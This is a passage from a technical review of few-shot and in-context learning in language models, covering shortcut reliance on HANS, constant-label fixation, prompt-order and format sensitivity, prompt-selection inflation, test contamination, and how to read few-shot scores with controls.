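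Adding three MNLI demonstrations often worsened performance on HANS. The next table shows results for the phrase rule. Each cell gives accuracy on pairs where the rule is right, followed by accuracy on conflict items. The last column is for prompts with an instruction to reason step by step and no demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
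| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 94.0 / 92.0 | 96.0 / 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5 / 40.2 | 96.7 / 9.3 | 78.7 / 35.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 77.8 / 34.9 | 99.6 / 1.6 | 72.0 / 25.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 95.9 / 0.8 | 92.4 / 12.1 | 53.9 / 41.7 |

With three demonstrations, Llama-2 70B answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair, much as BERT did after fine-tuning. It still scored 57.8% on ordinary MNLI items, so it wasn't giving that answer to everything. ChatGLM3-6B probably gave a single answer to every item. With demonstrations, it scored 100% on one half of every HANS set and 0% on the other, and its 35.6% on ordinary items was close to chance for three labels. We therefore can't tell from its HANS scores whether it relied on word overlap.

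Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. One of their examples, Llama-2 13B, improved by 40.9 points on the conflict items in this table but lost 42 points on the other half, so its average stayed at about 48%. It answered "entailment" less often but got no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. GPT-4's improvement is real, since it kept its accuracy on the other half. Llama-2 70B's improvement on word overlap is also real, since its average over the two halves rose from 54% to 72%.

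Reasoning steps can also contain the shortcut. Gemini-Pro had to decide whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended them. In its analysis, it wrote that the second sentence "simply restates the same idea", and it wrongly answered "entailment".

A model may also write correct-looking steps and ignore them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong studied this in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) by training small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. In the chain "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96", a model can get the final number from the middle step or calculate it directly from the question. Both methods fit clean data perfectly, so the researchers changed the middle step to see whether the answer changed to match.

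With clean data, the models used the middle step, which needs one operation instead of two. When the researchers put enough random errors into the middle steps of the training data, the models learned to calculate the answer from the question and ignore the step they had written. This took more noise when the question was harder to solve directly. Ease matters here too, but the easier rule, using the written step, is the one a reader would want. These three-layer networks learned only arithmetic, so they show how unfaithful steps can arise but not how common they are in language models.

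Agents that choose their own tools can also learn misleading cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on factual and mathematical questions, with a meaningless marker planted in some of the factual ones. It reports that adding the marker to maths problems later triggered many unnecessary web searches. A marker planted just as unevenly in the maths questions had almost no effect on how often the agents ran code for factual ones, so an imbalance in the data doesn't guarantee a shortcut.

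### When every demonstration has the same label

The simplest misleading pattern is a constant label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model preferred "dog" to "cat" more than 12% of the time, and four never did. Similar failures occurred with sentiment, temperature and size.

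The 12% figure covers only items of the class missing from the demonstrations. A model that always answers "cat" gets every cat right, so it would score about 50% on a balanced test. The test sets are small, with 10 items per class in the basic set-up. The controls are also weak. With balanced demonstrations, three of the six models scored between 51% and 56% on the animal task, barely above guessing, although Liu reports 90 to 100% for several models with no demonstrations. The basic effect is still believable, because it is large and appears in every model and task.

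Liu argues that the results contradict the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, but a Bayesian learner would also infer a constant answer. Suppose it considers only the labels and starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary task over one in which the answer is always "cat". If the ordinary task uses both labels equally often, each "cat" is twice as likely under the constant task. Eight "cat" labels multiply the odds of the constant task by 2⁸ = 256, making it the more likely task by about 2.6 to 1. A single "dog" label would rule it out. This fits Liu's finding that Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right after seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none after eight "cat" labels.

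Liu's main argument is that a Bayesian learner should find varied nonsense labels uninformative and return to sensible answers. When the demonstrations used "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models instead gave these words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. But a learner that has seen eight examples with nonsense labels should expect another nonsense label, even if it can't tell which one.

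The nonsense labels may not have suppressed "dog" at all. In a version of the task with four animals, the correct word had a probability of at most 0.2% with no demonstrations, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer should be an animal's name. Models also don't treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers, contrary to Liu's claim. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" 35% and 41% of the probability.

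Liu also found that the middle layers of two models favour the correct animal before later layers override it, and argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian theory describes a model's predictions, not the order in which its layers compute them, so a network could well identify the animal first and determine later which answer the prompt requires.

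The effect of order is harder to explain with a simple Bayesian learner. One correct "dog" demonstration immediately before the test item raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. This result rules out a learner that ignores order, but Xie and colleagues' theory allows order to matter.

### Do larger models take more shortcuts?

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* found that larger models followed flipped labels better than smaller ones. Tang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues report that larger models are also more prone to shortcuts. Both results could arise because larger models learn more from their demonstrations, including both planted cues and reversed labels, while smaller models fall back on what they learned in pretraining.

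*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* gives a theoretical version of this idea. In its analysis, smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features and larger ones cover more of them, so irrelevant features distract larger models more easily. This adds to the simple explanation, because learning more from the prompt doesn't by itself favour the trigger when sentiment fits the labels equally well, as it does in Tang and colleagues' prompts.

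The evidence that larger models take more shortcuts is mixed. With the trigger word, OPT-13B did much worse than the three smaller OPT models on both sets of reviews, but those three showed no steady trend with size. With the trigger sentence, OPT-13B was the least affected of the four on product reviews. Tang and colleagues also claim the trend for a task in which models extract names and dates, but their results show the opposite. When a word marked the wrong name in questions about films, OPT-1.3B lost 15.6 points and OPT-13B lost 6.6.

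The Llama-2 results are more consistent, but only when the prompt contains demonstrations. On word-overlap conflict items, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% after three MNLI demonstrations. Without demonstrations, all three scored between 40% and 42%. This supports the idea that demonstrations affect larger models more. It doesn't show that the 70-billion-parameter model learned the overlap rule from them, because fewer than 2% of random sets of three MNLI examples would contain one that supports the full rule.

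A single ability is therefore a plausible partial explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would give the same models flipped labels, planted triggers, and then conflict items that break the link between trigger and label. If one ability is responsible, the models that follow flipped labels best should also be the quickest to adopt the trigger and to drop it.

Trends with size can also reverse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie and Lyzhov (2023) collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. They list correct but misleading demonstrations and an easier distractor task among the likely causes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and found that performance on some of these tasks recovered at the largest sizes. On the four tasks where performance still declined with size, a single demonstration stopped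 or reversed the decline. Results from models with 13 or 70 billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to the much more capable models of 2026.

### Removing a known cue at test time

Training a model to resist cues is difficult because some cues are worth following. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that one such method makes models follow cues less without making them more selective about which ones they follow. In the study's tests with misleading demonstrations, the models often answered each demonstration before the test question, so a program that read only the first line scored the wrong answer.

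Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and edit the input instead. Suppose a model has to decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and it relies on gender. A second model rewrites the biography once for each gender and leaves the rest alone. The classifier reads both versions, and the method averages its answers:

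$$f_w(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

Here τ(x, s) is the text x edited so that the cue has the value s, M is the model's probability of "attorney", and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. Because the method uses every version regardless of the original gender, fixed weights remove the cue's effect if the edits are accurate.

Choosing the best weights is harder. Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. A male cue multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a female cue divides them by 19. If the job details alone support a probability of 0.70, the model gives about 0.98 for the male version of the biography and 0.11 for the female one. Averaging these with equal weights gives 0.54, which is too low. The average still ranks biographies in the right order, because it rises whenever the job details provide stronger evidence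 for "attorney".

The optimal weight for each version is the probability, in the training data, of that gender given the job details. Here it is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 for the male version and 0.32 for the female one, and the weighted average of the predictions is exactly 0.70. But this calculation requires the training proportions, which in general can't be recovered from the trained model and unlabelled test data. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works only if those probabilities match the training data and the edits differ only in the cue. Their full method checks for signs that these conditions fail, and uses equal weights if it finds any.

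To test the method, they fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong cue, then tested them on data with the cue reversed. They measured how often a model ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. When training covered both the text and the label, the method raised this figure from 0.27 to 0.93 on the biographies, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. It raised the figure from 0.06 to 0.73 in another task, where models graded maths solutions that came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Without fine-tuning, the figure on this task rose from 0.11 to 0.61, so the method removed most of the harm from the user's opinion, but the models still judged the solutions poorly.

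The method works only if someone already knows what the cue is, can list its possible values and can edit it without changing anything relevant to the answer. Pronouns and a user's stated opinion are easy to replace. Word overlap in NLI is harder to change, because rewording the hypothesis can affect whether the premise entails it.

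## How to read a few-shot score

Suppose a model answers 84% of test items correctly after 16 demonstrations. People use a score like this to judge whether the model performs the task, meaning that its answers depend on the intended feature. A company that wants its mail sorted cares only about that. People also use the score to judge whether the model learned the task from the demonstrations, which matters for the claim that a model can pick up a new rule from a prompt. The score alone isn't enough to establish either, because a model can reach 84% in several other ways.

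### A control for each rival explanation

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model already knew the task | Remove the demonstrations | The score hardly falls |
| The demonstrations only show the labels and format | Use random labels | The score hardly falls but is well above the score without demonstrations |
| The model relies on what the label words usually mean | Flip the labels, or replace them with unrelated words | The model keeps the usual labels after a flip, or falls to chance with unrelated words |
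| The instruction supplies the task | Use an irrelevant instruction | The score falls sharply |
| The model copies labels from similar examples | Run a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same examples | The classifier does about as well as the model |
| A cue in the examples predicts the label | Test on conflict items | The score falls below chance |
| Someone chose the prompt using the test data | Fix the prompt first, then use untouched test items | The score falls |
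| The model saw the test items in training | Write new items | The score falls |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The controls are comparable only if they use the same test items and the same few sampled sets of demonstrations, because a new set can change the score by itself.

### An invented example

A landlord sorts tenants' messages into "urgent" and "routine", and receives equal numbers of each. A repair is urgent if waiting would be dangerous or cause damage. Tone is a spurious cue that matches the correct label for 85% of messages, with upset ones urgent and calm ones routine. The other 15% are conflict items, such as a calm report of a gas smell. In the 16 demonstrations, tone happens to match every label.

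The table gives accuracy in percent for two models. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 correctly labelled demonstrations | 84 | 84 |
| No demonstrations | 82 | 50 |
| Random labels | 83 | 52 |
| Flipped labels, scored against the landlord's labels | 79 | 19 |
| Labels "foo" and "bar" | 55 | 82 |
| Irrelevant instruction | 83 | 84 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote on the same demonstrations | 60 | 60 |
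| Conflict items only | 80 | 10 |

Model A performs the task but didn't learn it from the demonstrations. It does almost as well without them, gives its usual answers when the labels are flipped, and can't match "foo" and "bar" to the right categories. It also correctly labels the calm report of a gas smell as urgent.

Model B did learn from the demonstrations, but it learned the wrong rule, which is to sort by tone. It is at chance without them, reverses its answers when the labels flip, and scores well with "foo" and "bar" as labels. Without the last row, it would look like a model that had learned the landlord's task, but that row shows that it gets only 10% of the conflict items right. Its overall score is still about 84% because it gets 97% of all other messages right (0.85 × 97 + 0.15 × 10 ≈ 84).

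The landlord should choose model A. Someone studying how models learn from prompts would find model B more interesting.

The irrelevant instruction made no difference to either model, because model A could recognise the task from the messages and label words, and model B took its rule from the demonstrations. The nearest-neighbour vote scored far below both models, so copying the label of the most similar message can't explain much of either score.

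### What the controls leave open

When random labels don't change the score, the model may know the task or may be unable to do it. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found both cases in models with up to 40 billion parameters. It judged whether a model had recognised a task by looking for the task's name in the model's internal representations. For example, a model that has recognised a list of countries and capitals should represent the word "capital" strongly at the position of a label. When models recognised the task and no demonstration resembled the test item, random labels did little harm. When models didn't recognise the task, even correct labels didn't help much, because almost all the models tended to repeat the label of the first demonstration. The random-label test is therefore informative only if the model does clearly better than chance with correct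 labels, which GPT-J did not on RTE.

A low score without demonstrations doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The prompt may not specify which words to answer with, as in Liu's animal task. Listing the allowed labels in the instruction makes the comparison with the few-shot score fairer.

A model that keeps giving its usual labels when the labels in its examples are flipped may still be able to learn a mapping that doesn't contradict its training. Success with unrelated labels may only mean that the model attached new names to a distinction it already made. If an irrelevant instruction doesn't lower the model's score, the model may still be able to follow a proper one.

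If a nearest-neighbour vote scores as well as the model, as it nearly did in parts of the annotation audit, that doesn't prove the model copies, because the two could be right about different items. Comparing their answers item by item helps. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested copying more directly by placing the test item among the demonstrations with a wrong label. On tasks the models didn't recognise, they usually gave that wrong label, and the larger models almost always did. On tasks they did recognise, the wrong label still lowered accuracy, but larger models relied more on what they already knew.

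Conflict items test only the cues that someone has thought of. Model B, for example, would pass a test in which long messages were routine and short ones were urgent.

### Prompts chosen with extra labelled examples

A few-shot result can depend on hundreds of labelled examples that never appear in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. The researcher tries many prompts on a large labelled set, keeps the best, and reports that the prompt used five examples. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only those five examples, even for choosing the prompt.

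Perez and colleagues measured the difference on LAMA, a benchmark in which models complete factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They used nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, with five examples and about 12 candidate prompts for each type of fact. To choose a prompt using only the five examples, they tried cross-validation, in which four examples go in the prompt, the fifth is the test item, and the process repeats until each example has been tested. They also tried minimum description length, which Lovering and colleagues had used to measure extractability.

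Prompts chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results in the smaller models. Choosing a prompt in these ways also carried about a 27% chance of losing around 13% in accuracy compared with the average prompt. Shah (2021), in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, estimated from these results that typical published scores on this benchmark were 3 to 5 points too high.

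The same problem affected comparisons between methods. ADAPET, a form of prompt-based fine-tuning, averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, when Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings with the validation data. This put it ahead of two earlier methods, which averaged 74.1 and 76.8. When the researchers chose the same two settings from the 32 training examples, ADAPET averaged 73.0, below both.

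Choosing the prompt with the highest score can inflate the result through luck, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts on 200 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the highest of ten independent scores would average about 75%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the prompts are tested on the same items and their errors are correlated. Testing the chosen prompt on new items removes this inflation, but not the advantage of having used 200 labelled items to find a better prompt.

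The practice continues in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, which compared nine prompt set-ups for each model and dataset. Its main results give the best of the nine, chosen on the same items used for scoring. Phi-4-mini, for example, scored 80.7% on MNLI with 15 demonstrations, but with one to five, its predictions collapsed to a single label. The study also reports the other set-ups and averages over ten samples of demonstrations, so a reader can see the difference. But someone with only a few labelled examples couldn't have known which set-up to use.

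Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they tried and how they chose among them, count all the examples that influenced any decision, and ideally run the final test only once.

### Order, label bias and format

Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt could take an early model from excellent accuracy to little better than guessing. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled film reviews after seeing four examples, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of those examples.

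Zhao, Wallace and colleagues traced much of the variation in GPT-3's few-shot accuracy to three biases. The model favoured labels that were common in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common in pretraining text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. When it classified encyclopedia entries without examples, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two classes were equally common.

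These biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction, so a model can score badly while still distinguishing the classes well. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive. Raising the cut-off for labelling a review positive from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given it 94% accuracy.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues developed a correction, called contextual calibration, that needs no labelled data. They replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and see which label the model prefers. They then divide each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

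$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \frac{p(c \mid \text{prompt}, x)}{p(c \mid \text{prompt}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

With one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Suppose it then gives a review a 60% chance. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. The review looked positive only because the prompt biased the model toward that answer. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

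Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) that the order of the demonstrations still mattered after calibration. They tried all 24 orders of four film reviews. Some gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. How well an order worked for one model barely predicted how well it worked for another, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 was stable across orders on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation rose to 7.3 points when the task was separating subjective from objective sentences.

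Bad orders usually made a model give almost every input the same label. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues used this to choose orders without labelled data. They had the model generate its own test inputs and preferred orders that spread its answers across the labels. This raised accuracy by a relative 13% on average. The method could mislead when one class is much more common than the others, as in the hate speech data.

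Formatting had similar effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Changing the format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points in a different format. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across several formats instead of a single score.

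### How sensitive newer models are

The order of demonstrations still matters in newer models, but its effects look smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for changing the demonstrations themselves. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations. A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

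Li, Wang and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order for the demonstrations by testing candidate orders on separate labelled data, but performance kept improving until they had about 250 of these extra examples. A prompt with 8 carefully ordered demonstrations may therefore have used over 250 labelled examples. Perez and colleagues criticised this use of extra labelled data. Orders that worked well on one set of maths problems did no better than average on another.

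Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when they scored the open models by which answer option had the highest probability, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

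Sclar and colleagues also scored models mainly by the probabilities of the answer options, so part of the variation they found may have the same cause. But a model's average score can be stable even when its answers to individual questions change with the template. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, this was true of 48%. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, which is fair for the average score but less so for the answer to a single question.

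Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models by measuring how small changes to a prompt alter the way combinations of input words contribute to the output. Larger models, fine-tuned models and dense models (where every input uses all the weights) were less sensitive, and few-shot examples also reduced sensitivity. This is compatible with Sclar and colleagues' earlier finding that size, instruction tuning and more examples didn't eliminate sensitivity to formatting.

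### Test items in the training data

A model that memorised the test answers in training would look much like model A. It would do well without demonstrations and with random labels, and its answers might not change when the labels are flipped. It could also pass a published set of conflict items, such as HANS, if that set was in its training data too. A reader couldn't use its score to answer either question, because the model may fail on items it hasn't seen.

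It is hard to confirm from scores alone that a model has already seen the test data. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Llama-3.1-8B did best of five models on SciTail, a set of science questions converted to natural language inference (NLI), though Gemma 2 clearly beat it on the other two datasets. The researchers could not tell whether Llama had trained on similar tasks or had seen the test data.

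New items are the best control, such as Kossen and colleagues' private messages or the new NLI items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used.

A lower score on new items doesn't prove memorisation, because the new items may be harder. One check is to test an older model whose training ended before either set of items was published. If the older model scores about the same on both sets but a newer model scores lower on the new set, memorisation becomes more likely.

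### Demonstrations and models that reason at length

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they may not need examples in the prompt at all. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), higher-quality worked solutions written by stronger models usually beat the traditional examples on two sets of maths problems, but they brought little or no improvement over a prompt with no examples.

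Demonstrations can even lower a model's accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, had written for similar problems. On AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so its exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

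The models often treated a similar problem as the same problem. One demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, each with a sum of about 18, to make two numbers as close as possible. When a new problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, the model reused the idea and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. Wang, Liang and colleagues object that the model ignored the rules for divisibility by 22. But its conclusion happens to be correct, so this example shows that the model copied, not that it made a wrong step.

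Wang, Liang and colleagues then had models compare the two problems, list strategies that might transfer, and solve the new problem without seeing the worked solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% to 48%. The demonstrations evidently contained something useful, but the models didn't use it well when they could copy the worked solution. The extra steps also gave the models more chance to reason about each problem.

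*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of maths problems. Adding either five worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy in 72% of cases. On AIME 2024, the examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10% to 43.3%.

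The scores without demonstrations are suspiciously low, though. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 10%, well below the 36.7% of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series. Without examples, the models also often wrote fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and at other times their reasoning on one problem contained hundreds of expressions of self-doubt. The demonstrations may have helped mainly by showing a format that corrected this behaviour, rather than by teaching any mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model had less of this problem on AIME, and demonstrations lowered its score from 36.7% to 23.3%.

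Experiments with much longer prompts give better evidence that reasoning models can use demonstrations. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions. With more examples, models without built-in reasoning often got worse at maths, but reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning. Given the same 128 examples with its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.8%.

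Comparing 16 examples with 128 doesn't show whether 128 are better than none, so this result doesn't directly contradict Wang, Liang and colleagues. The two studies' findings on examples similar to the test question are also consistent. Chung and colleagues found that such examples helped models sort bank customers' questions but worked less well on reasoning tasks than dissimilar or unselected examples. Similar questions often have the same label in a classification task, but similar reasoning problems often need different solutions. A nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore a useful control for a classification score but a poor one for a maths score.

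Order also mattered more as Chung and colleagues added worked solutions, whereas adding classification examples made it matter less. They take this as a sign that the models learn from the examples instead of matching patterns. Arranging 64 examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised scores on one maths task by up to 5.4 points. But sensitivity to order is weak evidence of learning, since GPT-3's sensitivity came from a bias towards the most recent label. Giving these models worked solutions with deliberate errors, as was done with PaLM, would better test whether they use the mathematics in the examples.
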